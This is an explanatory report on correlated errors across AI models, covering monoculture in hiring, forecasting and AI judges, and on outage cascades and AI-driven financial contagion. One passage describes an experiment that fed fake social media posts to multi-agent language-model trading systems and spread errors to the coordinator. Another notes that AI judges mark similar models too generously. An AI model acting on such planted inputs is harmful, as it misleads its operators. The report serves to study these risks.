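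The harm depends on how accurate the algorithm is. If it found an outstanding candidate less than 80 percent of the time, the firms would not both buy it. Above 87.5 percent, they would make more outstanding hires by sharing it than by using their own evaluators.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, there is some level of accuracy at which both firms adopt the algorithm and hire worse people as a result. The first condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top choice is better on average than its second choice. The second is that the firm choosing second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Several standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions. In one well-known model, however, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in another a firm can gain by using the same ranking as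 its rival.

The losses in the examples were small. In one case with three candidates, the two firms' hires were worth about 4 percent less. With three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire fell from 0.552 to 0.551. The proof shows that such losses can occur under its assumptions, but not that they have occurred in any actual labour market.

Raghavan has since become less worried about the problem. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, call the 2021 gap modest and point out that if all its competitors rely on one ranking, a firm can profit by looking for good candidates the ranking misses. They also simulated a shared algorithm that averaged every firm's independent evaluation of each candidate. It chose better people than the firms did separately, because every decision used all the firms' evaluations. It is unclear whether anyone could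 build such an algorithm, since firms would have to keep producing the evaluations it was meant to replace.

The objection they take most seriously is that a shared algorithm can limit learning. If it underrates someone early on, nobody hires that person, so nobody discovers the mistake. Firms with separate algorithms try more kinds of people, and in the simulations they collectively learned more about who was good. But a shared algorithm that combined all the firms' starting information did about as well on this measure.

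### People whom every firm rejects

Critics of monoculture worry most about systemic exclusion, in which every decision-maker rejects the same person. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures a related effect by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. If three employers each wrongly reject 10 percent of good applicants and their errors are independent, all three should reject the same one in 1,000. If all three actually reject 20 in 1,000, the ratio is 20.

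In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated hiring with real résumés and job descriptions. Twenty firms advertised the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms ranked people at random and independently, an applicant's chance of getting no interviews would be 0.75 to the power 20, or 0.3 percent. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. Applicants therefore had about the same chance of getting at least one interview as they would have had with only five or six firms ranking at random. If all 20 firms had used the same model, they would have rejected the same 75 percent of applicants.

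However, random ranking is a poor null model for hiring because it gives almost everyone an interview somewhere, including unsuitable applicants. Twenty perfect judges of talent would agree completely and correctly reject 75 percent of applicants everywhere. The difference between 0.3 and 20 percent therefore includes correct agreement as well as shared error, and Kim and colleagues accept that some of this exclusion may be justified.

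Getting an interview is also different from getting a job. Hedden and Raghavan argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. With a shared algorithm, a candidate who narrowly misses one job is next in line for another, whereas with separate algorithms, someone every firm ranks second can end up without a job. Sharing an algorithm changes who is left out, but Hedden and Raghavan find no general reason to expect it to exclude a whole social group more often.

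A second simulation by Kim and colleagues supports part of this argument. Sixty applicants competed for 30 jobs, so half would miss out under any arrangement. When all firms used one model, successful applicants got jobs they liked better, because the same people received most of the offers and could choose among them. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of people with the time to send many applications. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when firms ranked applicants at random, but only about twice as likely when firms shared a model.

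Among the arrangements that used language models, firms did best when each picked one of the latest models. These models made more similar errors than a random selection did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Firms did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model.

The argument about fixed places doesn't apply to every decision. If the software in every hospital misses the same tumour, no other patient gains from the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work, and shared errors may well do more harm there than in hiring.

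### Agreement on wrong answers

Using different models protects people only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both got wrong. They used multiple-choice answers from 71 models on HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford, and 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face.

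When two models both answered a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, models agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. But more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although no published information linked the two.

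*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend, using a measure of agreement that adjusts for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time would match on 82 percent of questions if their errors were independent (both right on 81 percent, both wrong on 1 percent). If they match on 91 percent, they score 0.5, because 91 is halfway between 82 and 100. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

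Developers increasingly use AI models to grade other models, and a judge that shares a model's error will mark it as correct. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 percent of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, with known answers, the Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

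Shared errors also weaken majority votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote could not identify which model was right.

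The comparison with random guessing probably exaggerates how unusual this agreement is, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who don't know the capital of Australia often say Sydney without copying one another. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike and doesn't adjust for some questions being harder than others.

### Three forecasters that count as one

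Forecasting questions have no tempting multiple-choice options, and researchers can check the answers later. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. A forecast's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between errors across the three pairs of models was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

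Averaging several forecasts helps because independent errors partly cancel out. If n forecasts have equally large errors and every pair has correlation r, the average is only as reliable as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasts. For three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77, that is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2. With a correlation of 0.2, in the range Spiro cites for human forecasters, three would count as about 2.1. Adding more models wouldn't help much, since even an unlimited number with a correlation of 0.77 would count as only 1.3. (Spiro gives 1.3 as the figure for three.)

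Some of the 0.77 correlation must come from events that nobody could have foreseen, so it doesn't show that the models made the same avoidable mistakes. Suppose three forecasters each give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads. Their errors are identical on every toss, so the correlation is 1, yet none of them could have done better.

But chance does not explain everything, because all three models overestimated the probability of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The Metaculus community was also much more accurate, with a Brier score (the average squared error) of 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. However, people could follow the news while a question was open, while the models received only the question and some background.

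Spiro then tested whether the models' errors had spread to human forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but also towards the truth. After adjusting for the movement towards the truth, a gap of 10 percentage points between model and community was associated with a shift of about 0.2 points towards the model, which was not statistically significant. The data were compatible with anything from a 0.3-point shift away from the models to a 0.7-point shift towards them.

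This is only weak evidence that there was no effect. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, a study of this size would have had only a 23 percent chance of detecting it. The second reading of each forecast came from early 2023, before any of the three models had been released, so forecasters could only have consulted earlier models. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled and less likely than most people to copy a chatbot.

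A third study compared the subjects on which models and people were too optimistic. Across five subjects, the correlation between the models' pattern and people's was 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards. Spiro suggests that the models learned their biases from human writing. That is plausible, but five subjects are too few to establish it, and the change after ChatGPT could easily be due to chance.

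### How much agreement should one expect?

The strongest challenge to this research is *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which argues that nobody can say models agree too much without first deciding how much agreement to expect. Garg and Raghavan helped start the work they are challenging. Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 hiring model, and Garg co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues.

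Jo and colleagues reanalyzed the two leaderboards with a null model that accounts for difficulty. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, then predicts how likely the model is to answer correctly. They applied it to each answer option separately, so that a tempting wrong answer counted as a difficult item. They then checked whether pairs of models still made the same errors more often than predicted.

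On HELM, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, it shrank but did not disappear. Much of what earlier studies had called monoculture could therefore be models succeeding on easy questions and failing on hard ones.

Their other experiment shows how this adjustment can hide real monoculture. When Jo and colleagues analysed only the OpenAI models on HELM, the models' errors seemed unrelated, although the models presumably share much of their training and design. The similarity among the OpenAI models reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. In a more controlled test, they used 40 models of the same type, called random forests, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. These models also seemed independent until the researchers analysed them alongside models of other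 types.

Researchers have to estimate a question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so they could mistake an error shared by every model for a sign that the question is hard. Suppose a whole class learned history from a textbook that gives the wrong date for a battle. An examiner who saw only that class's answers would conclude that the question was very hard. Results from a class with a different textbook would show that the question was easy and the first textbook was wrong. If all available AI models had learned the same error, researchers would have no other models to compare them with.

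Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain away any amount of agreement. For example, each question could be given a hidden label that lists which models will answer it correctly. Once the label is known, no correlation remains between the models' answers. For three models, eight labels cover every possibility. These labels don't explain why the models agree, but they show that data alone cannot establish whether models agree more than they should. Researchers have to decide in advance, and defend, which reasons for agreement count as innocent. A second theorem shows that a more varied set of models and questions makes the estimates of ability and difficulty more stable.

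By these standards, the results differ between the two leaderboards. On HELM, Jo and colleagues cannot tell whether the models are independent or too alike for the test to work. On Hugging Face, the models fell into two groups that matched their developers more closely than their subject strengths. The researchers conclude that these models show some real monoculture.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to address the problem of tempting answers in another way. For each pair of models, it uses all the other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question would match, and takes that rate as the baseline. This is much fairer than assuming that all wrong options are equally attractive. But if the other models have the same flaw as the pair, the baseline includes that flaw and the result doesn't show it, as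 in the OpenAI experiment.

### Does switching provider help?

A patient who gets the same bad advice from three chatbots is misled whether the question was hard or the chatbots learned from the same faulty source, so excluding shared errors caused by difficulty would understate the harm. The cause still matters for choosing a remedy. If one company's training is at fault, the patient can switch to another company's chatbot. If all the leading companies trained on the same misleading text, the patient needs a system with different sources, or a doctor. If the patient's message lacks the information needed to answer the question, every chatbot will struggle until a test provides it.

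Recent measurements suggest that switching between leading providers adds little independence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), six leading models judged which of two answers was better. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between judges from different providers and 0.40 between judges in Google's Gemini family. The overall correlation was 0.44, so the six judges together provided about as much evidence as 1.9 independent judges would. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. Their errors had correlations of roughly 0.65 on measures that limit the effect of extreme questions, and errors were not detectably more alike within model families than between them.

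Mixing leading models with openly downloadable ones gave much more independence, since the two groups' errors had a correlation of only 0.07. But the downloadable models were less accurate, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* notes that the mixture with the most independent evidence didn't always produce the most accurate vote.

The average correlation between pairs of models also can't show how often every model fails at once, which is what matters to someone who plans to keep trying other models. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong, and each pair has exactly one wrong answer in common. If that question is the same for every pair, all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions. If it is different for each pair, they never all fail together, even though the error rates and pairwise correlations are the same.

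Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore counted these total failures directly, using 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. An estimate based on the correlations between each pair of models had predicted 2.3 percent. Seventeen problems are not many, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model.

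On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, by contrast, at least one of 52 models was right. But if 52 models guessed independently among four options, at least one would almost certainly be right. Chen tested this by removing the options from 79 such questions and asking for written answers. Every model then failed the same ten questions, or 12.7 percent. Five AI judges marked the answers, so errors the judges share may have affected the count. Still, users seldom give a chatbot four options to choose from, and the multiple-choice tests behind much of this research may make failure by every model look rarer than it is.

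In Chen's comparison, three different models of similar accuracy beat three separate answers from the best single model by 2.7 percentage points on average. But when the models differed in quality, a majority vote usually did worse than the best model alone. For most users, the safest way to reduce wrong answers is to use the most accurate model available and check important answers against something other than another chatbot. A second provider is still useful as a backup if the first one goes offline.

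### Training models to fail differently

Developers could also try to prevent shared errors during training. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies mathematically whether one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person. The answer depends on whether the errors come from the data or from random choices during training, such as a model's starting settings.

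Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a well-qualified group with an unusual background, and the training data cover 1,000 people. There is a 37 percent chance that the data include nobody from that group. Every model trained on them may then reject the group's members, even if the developer retrains it many times with new random settings. Only more data can help. It takes about 4,600 people to reduce the chance of missing the group to 1 percent, and about 2,300 more for each further tenfold reduction. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the amount of data needed grows in this way for every method.

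If the data are adequate and the errors come from random choices, retraining works much better. If one training run in ten gets a particular applicant wrong, three separate runs on the same data will all get that applicant wrong only once in 1,000 times. Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for accurate methods whose prediction about a given person would rarely change if the developer drew a new sample of data but kept the random settings fixed. Because the data don't cause these methods' errors, retraining with new random settings gives each person a fresh chance at a correct prediction.

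Methods this stable need a great deal of data. Cohen and colleagues think it is usually more practical to divide the available data and train each model on a separate part, as long as each part is large enough to train an accurate one. A bank and its competitors could do this if they bought their software from the same vendor.

Nobody has yet shown that the approach works for large language models. The proofs concern yes-or-no classification, and Cohen and colleagues leave models built on shared pretrained components to future work. If leading chatbots share errors because the public text they learned from is wrong or incomplete, training another chatbot on the same text is unlikely to correct those errors, even if a different company does it.

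## Can one failure bring down many AI-dependent services?

A second AI provider is a useful backup only if it keeps working when the first one fails, which depends on how the failure spreads. Many services may stop together because they share a supplier, such as a cloud computing company. This is called a correlated failure. A failure may also spread along a chain of dependence, as when a database stops, then the AI model that reads from it, then the booking service that calls the model. In finance, a failure can also spread between firms that have no contract with each other, through forced sales of assets that both own.

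### Five firms and two providers

Suppose three firms use an AI provider called North and two use one called South. Each provider goes down on one day in 100 through its own faults, and each cloud that hosts a provider goes down on one day in 200. All these failures are independent. Without a backup, a firm is offline about 5.5 days a year.

Now every firm signs up with the other provider as a backup. If North and South run on different clouds, a firm goes offline only when both fail on the same day, which happens about once every 12 years. If they run on the same cloud, each firm is still offline for 1.9 days a year, nearly always because the cloud is down.

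The worst case, in which all five firms stop together, happens only when both providers are down. Backups don't change how often that happens, but moving one provider to a different cloud makes it far rarer.

Backups can also create a cascade. Suppose South has enough computers for only four firms. When North fails, its three customers switch to South, which becomes overloaded and fails, so the two firms already using South stop as well.

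Even a successful switch to a backup model can concentrate mistakes. *Contingent Exposure Routing for Financial AI* (Gupta, 2026) studies financial firms whose AI models make independent errors. The expected squared effect of these errors on a market price is then proportional to the sum of the squares of each model's share of trading. With eight equal firms each using a different model, that sum is 8 × (1/8)², or 0.125. If four models fail and their firms all move to the same remaining model, that model handles five-eighths of the trading and the sum rises to 0.44. If the firms instead spread evenly over the four remaining models, the sum rises only to 0.25. A dashboard that tracked only whether the service was working would show no problem in either case.

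Gupta also simulated 60 invented networks of 48 institutions using six models. Compared with dividing institutions about evenly among the surviving models, choosing backups according to what each institution held reduced the risk by 6.6 percent when one model failed and 10.5 percent when two did. When the errors came from the recorded answers of four OpenAI models, the reduction was only 3.3 percent. Not sending every institution to the same backup probably matters more than matching backups to holdings. No choice of backup helps if all the models make the same errors, and the errors of leading models overlap considerably.

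### What maps of AI dependence show

The example assumes that somebody knows who relies on whom. *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford, is one public attempt to map this. It linked 262 datasets, models and applications from 63 organisations through 356 dependencies. Such a map can reveal a hub, such as a dataset used to train many models. The Stanford map relies mostly on public information, so it misses the private contract under which a hospital's software supplier sends requests to a particular model.

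Open models are easier to trace. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. They built family trees by linking adapted models to the models they were based on. Related models tended to resemble each other, though two models adapted from the same parent were usually more alike than a parent and its child.

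These trees are more useful for finding shared flaws than for predicting outages. If a popular parent model contains a hidden weakness, thousands of descendants may inherit it. But a company that has downloaded a descendant to its own computers can keep using it even if the parent disappears from the website.

A few companies dominate further down the supply chain. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) cites estimates that Amazon has about 30 percent of the world's cloud market, Microsoft 21 percent and Google 13 percent, while Nvidia supplies about 92 percent of the specialised chips in data centres. A cloud failure stops services within minutes, whereas a halt in chip production would leave existing data centres running and slow their expansion. Market share is a poor guide to how many customers would lose service at once, since each cloud company runs many separate data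 centres and an outage may affect only some of them.

In 2024, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed UK financial firms about their use of AI. The top three cloud providers accounted for 73 percent of the cloud providers that firms named, and the top three model providers accounted for 44 percent of the model providers named. The survey measured concentration, but to predict the damage from an outage, a supervisor would also need to know how long each firm could manage without its supplier and whether it had ever tested switching to another.

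### What happened in real outages

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, fewer than 1 percent of those running Windows, but many of them were in airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff still had to repair many of the computers by hand.

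The CrowdStrike outage was a correlated failure, since no computer passed the fault to another. Cascades followed inside some organisations. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-tracking software could not keep up with the changes caused by the first cancellations. Other airlines recovered much sooner, so a map of which airlines used CrowdStrike would not have predicted which ones suffered most.

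The Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025 was more of a true cascade. By Amazon's account, two automated processes interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a database service in northern Virginia. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but the system that starts new virtual servers depended on the database and by then had too large a backlog to clear. Problems then spread to the service that distributes traffic among servers, and full recovery took about 14 hours from the first fault. The outage disrupted Snapchat, some British banks and the AI search engine Perplexity, among many others.

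A month later, an outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic between websites and their visitors, disrupted two rival AI providers at once. On 18 November 2025, a file that Cloudflare uses to detect automated visitors grew too large for its software to handle, and both ChatGPT and Claude became unavailable to many users. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. A firm that kept Claude as its backup for ChatGPT might have had no working assistant that morning, even if the models were running normally.

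AI providers also depend on their own suppliers. On 26 December 2024, a power failure at a cloud provider's data centre took ChatGPT offline for several hours. OpenAI had copies of its databases elsewhere, but the cloud provider had to switch to them manually. Overload may also have caused failures in June 2024, when Claude and Perplexity had trouble on the same morning as ChatGPT. The news site TechCrunch suggested that ChatGPT's users had switched to the other two in large numbers, though the timing may have been a coincidence.

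In the CrowdStrike and Amazon outages, recovery took much longer than correcting the original fault. CrowdStrike's fault lasted 78 minutes, but customers dealt with the consequences for days. Amazon's lasted under three hours, but customers dealt with the consequences for most of a day. A model that includes only connections will miss this slow recovery, just as power-grid models based on connections alone misjudged blackouts.

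None of these outages set off a financial crisis. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of lecture slides, the economist Jon Danielsson argues that cyber incidents are costly but rarely threaten the whole financial system unless they happen when it is already under stress, as it was after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. If serious outages occur on two days a year and extreme market stress on five days a decade, the two would coincide by chance about once in 365 years. An attacker who waited for a day of market stress, or a panic that overloaded the computers, could make this much more likely.

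### How losses pass through loans and prices

A chain of bank defaults needs weak banks that are linked to one another, and Caccioli points out that sturdier banks between them stop defaults from spreading. Trouble can also pass from lenders to borrowers, as in a bank run, when depositors withdraw their money and the bank runs out of cash. Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day in March 2023. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* describes a scenario in which AI makes a run on a larger bank even faster.

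Forced sales can spread losses between firms that have not lent to each other. Suppose a fund borrows 90 million to buy bonds worth 100 million, and its lenders let it hold bonds worth at most ten times its own money. If the price falls by 2 percent, the fund's own 10 million shrinks to 8 million. It may now hold only 80 million of bonds, so it must sell 18 million of its remaining 98 million. If every 18 million sold lowers the price by another 1 percent, the fund has to keep selling, and the price ends up 3.6 percent below where it started.

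If two such funds own the bond, both sell at once and the price falls by 7.4 percent. Each fund followed a sensible limit and neither had lent to the other. AI could make this worse by leading more funds to buy the same bonds or to sell them at the same moment.

### Do AI traders move together?

The Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee tested this in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025) by repeating classic herding experiments with language models as the traders. In these experiments, each trader gets a private hint about what an asset is worth and can see what earlier traders did. The language models relied on their own hints more than people had, and followed the crowd less. They could still be led to herd when they were instructed to maximise profit and herding was the profitable choice.

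This is reassuring about imitation but much less so about shared causes, because the experiment gave the traders separate hints. If thousands of investors ask the same model about the same news, they may all sell without copying one another.

How an AI trader learned to trade also matters. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) describes experiments that replaced human investors with either Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, or language models, which read a description of the situation. European Central Bank simulations compared the same two approaches. According to Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance*, some of the trial-and-error programs acted together in ways that resembled a bank run, and the researchers linked this partly to the programs avoiding risk after bad outcomes. A program that once lost money by staying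 invested may always leave early afterward, and so never learn that staying is usually profitable.

The language models coordinated less, but their behaviour was more variable and harder to predict. But Alejandro Lopez-Lira, a finance researcher at the University of Florida, found "very strange, correlated trading behaviour" in strategies from language models, according to Risk.net's *Academic warns of systemic risk from AI-powered trading*. Whether AI traders herd depends on the type of program, its instructions and the information it receives, so these results don't support a general claim either way.

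Similar trades do not necessarily destabilise a market. In the mathematical model of *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026), investors who act on similar AI signals make prices more volatile, but this grows into a wider problem only if their trades also change the prices the AI predicts. The paper estimates that AI adoption is about 70 percent, but infers this from fund holdings becoming more alike, not from records of AI use. Holdings could also have become more alike for other reasons, such as funds copying the same stock index.

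*Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) argues that AI traders that interpret markets in similar ways can make a market fragile well before they become identical. Tests in calm markets may miss this risk. For example, two models might disagree on 95 days out of 100 but agree on the five when prices are crashing. Their average disagreement would suggest little risk, even though those five days should matter most to a regulator.

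An attacker could also try to cause errors in AI trading systems. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) fed fake negative social media posts to trading systems made up of several language models, some acting as analysts and one as coordinator. The posts changed the analysts' assessments, and the error spread to the coordinator, making returns materially worse. Some ways of organizing the models reduced the effect. The experiment covered few assets and short periods, and it measured damage inside a trading system, not to the wider market.

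### Stress tests of banks and payments

Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, simulates how an attack on an AI supplier can lead to bank failures. The model has 60 suppliers and 220 banks, and the best-connected supplier serves 194 of the banks. At each step, a compromised supplier can infect any other supplier that shares a customer with it. It also disrupts the banks that use it, especially those that depend heavily on AI. Badly disrupted banks pass losses to others through interbank exposures, and a bank fails when its incoming losses exceed a set share of its capital.

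On average, attacks on the most critical suppliers caused about 8.3 times the loss of attacks on mid-ranking ones, although their criticality scores were only about 3.1 times as high. This suggests damage could grow faster than a supplier's criticality. But Leytes, who works for the financial software company NICE Actimize, invented all the data, including the banks' balance sheets, and says no figure is a forecast for a real institution.

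The infection rule is especially doubtful. Security problems don't normally spread between two suppliers just because they share a customer, and in this network the largest supplier shares customers with nearly all the others. The simulation also treats an outage, a corrupted model and stolen data as the same kind of disruption. A bank would notice an outage at once, but might approve bad loans for weeks because of a corrupted model.

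In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2022), Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Lee stress-tested the US payment system using much better data, the records of actual payments between banks. They assumed that an attack left one large bank able to receive payments but not send them for a day, while other banks kept paying it as usual. Money would pile up at the attacked bank and others would run short. An attack on one of the five most active banks significantly reduced the cash reserves of 38 percent of the network on average.

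The study used measured payments but assumed the attack and the other banks' failure to react, so its result is conditional on both assumptions. The scenario did not involve AI, but a failure in AI software that handles a bank's payments could block them in the same way. To forecast the effects of AI failures from this result, researchers would also need to know how many banks let AI control payments, how often that software fails and how quickly staff could take over.

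*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers a worse case, in which an attack corrupts the records of a company that settles payments for many banks, or sends out a batch that nobody can reverse. Monitoring payments as they happen would catch this too late. Useful safeguards act earlier, such as confirming large batches through a separate channel or dividing settlement into isolated blocks. With ten equal blocks, one break-in could reach at most a tenth of the system, and an attacker would need ten to reach all of it. The protection would be much weaker if every block ran the same AI model with the same flaw.

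Nobody can check a complete model of this kind against past AI disasters the way insurers check flood models against flood records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, suggests testing parts of a model separately. For example, banks could switch off an AI supplier's service during a planned drill and time how long their staff take to restore payments. The model could then use a measured recovery time instead of a guess, even if the probability of an attack remained unknown.

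### What central banks conclude

Central banks take these dangers seriously but mostly describe what could happen. In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice loans. It also warned that AI trading could lead firms to act together in ways that make markets less stable. In the Bank's 2024 survey, only 2 percent of AI uses made decisions fully autonomously, so some of these warnings were more about future systems than existing ones.

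By 2026, the Bank was paying more attention to autonomous trading. Its deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in June that AI agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison and might require new rules (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The Bank was also exploring "kill switches" for trading, according to Computer Weekly (2026). Such a switch could stop a spiral of automated sales, but if it also stopped the programs that buy, investors who needed cash might find no buyers. In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee saw a risk that many AI agents responding to similar information would increase volatility and put pressure on firms' access to cash (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

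Advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, worry about reliance on a few AI providers, the use of similar models and the speed of automated reactions. They add that AI trained on past data may cope badly with unprecedented events. In their 2025 report, they propose changing banks' capital and cash requirements and strengthening the rules that pause trading when prices move too fast. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) think AI will make crises faster and more severe. They want central banks to have their own AI systems and emergency lending that starts automatically.

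Some remedies conflict, such as installing security updates faster and releasing them gradually. In July 2026, the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* warned that AI models can now find large numbers of security flaws, which leaves banks less time to install fixes before attackers strike. Installing updates faster would close those flaws sooner. But CrowdStrike's faulty update did so much damage because it reached millions of computers within 78 minutes, and a gradual release would have exposed the fault while most of them were still working.

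## Does AI-made misinformation spread like an infection?

A false story spreads only if people choose to pass it on, whereas a faulty update crashes a computer whatever its owner thinks. Researchers often model false stories as infections. If the comparison holds, AI that makes stories slightly more convincing could push the reproduction number, R, from just below 1 to just above it, and rumours that used to die out would spread through whole countries. If R is usually far below 1, more convincing rumours would reach somewhat more people but still die out.

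### From germs to rumours

The classic epidemic model sorts people into susceptible, infected and recovered. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026) describes how modellers apply these categories to the spread of stories. Susceptible people have not yet taken up the story, infected people share it, and recovered people have lost interest or seen it debunked. R, the average number of new sharers each sharer produces, is the number of people who see each share multiplied by the chance that a viewer shares it too. If 200 people see a post and one viewer in 400 reposts it, R is 0.5.

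A more detailed version adds people who have seen the story but not yet acted on it, and sceptics who have seen it and refuse to spread it. In this version, warning people about a false claim before they see it works like a vaccine, because it turns susceptible people into sceptics.

AI could raise the number of false stories, the chance that a viewer shares one, or the number of people who see each share. Raising the number of stories has much milder effects than the other two. If each post leads to 0.5 more on average (R = 0.5), each story produces an average of two posts, counting the original, so a thousand stories produce 2,000 posts and ten thousand produce 20,000. The harm grows in proportion to the number of stories. If AI instead made each story 20 percent more contagious, R would rise to 0.6 and a thousand stories would produce 2,500 posts. But the same increase would raise an R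 of 0.9 to 1.08, and the story would keep spreading until it ran short of new people.

### What a billion cascades looked like

For ordinary links on Twitter, R was far below 1. *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) traced about a billion cascades that began with a link to a news story, video, picture or petition posted between July 2011 and June 2012. On average, every ten original posts led to only three reposts. About 99 percent of posts were originals or reposts by the original poster's immediate followers, and only one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 posts.

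To find out how the rare large cascades had grown, the researchers measured "structural virality", the average number of steps between any two posts in a cascade. If 100 people repost a celebrity directly, the score is just under 2. If a link passes along a chain of 101 people, each reposting from the one before, the score is 34. Pictures and videos typically scored below 3, even with 10,000 or more reposts. Petitions, which few celebrities promote, scored between 7 and 8. The size of a link's largest single broadcast best explained its popularity.

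Some links did spread from person to person over many steps, but their speed of growth didn't distinguish them from other links. In a sample of cascades, the least viral and the most viral had growth curves of almost the same shape.

An infection model can reproduce much of this, but with posts that are less contagious than "going viral" suggests. Three reposts for every ten originals would give an R of about 0.23 if all posts were equally contagious. The simulation that best matched the larger cascades used an R of about 0.5 and a network where a few accounts had up to a million followers. Most links died out quickly, and a few became popular because they happened to reach a huge account. The simulated cascades still varied less in shape than those on Twitter.

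*The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (Goldstein, Watts and Goel, 2012) found very similar patterns in seven online settings, including games and messaging services. Broadcasts also dominated the largest cascades on the Chinese platform Weibo, according to *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020). On the news-sharing site Digg, people did not pass stories on the way standard infection models assume, and *Social Contagion* (2012) concludes that this kept cascades much smaller.

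### Is false news more contagious?

False news spread more like the popular image of a virus. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) followed about 126,000 Twitter cascades, from 2006 to 2017, of stories that fact-checkers had investigated. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 percent of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False stories also passed through longer chains of retweets.

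Vosoughi and colleagues found that users were 70 percent more likely to retweet a falsehood than a true story, after adjusting for differences between accounts such as follower counts. Larger audiences did not explain the gap, since accounts that spread falsehoods had fewer followers on average. Automated accounts sped up the spread of true and false stories equally, which suggests that human users caused the gap, possibly because the false stories were more novel.

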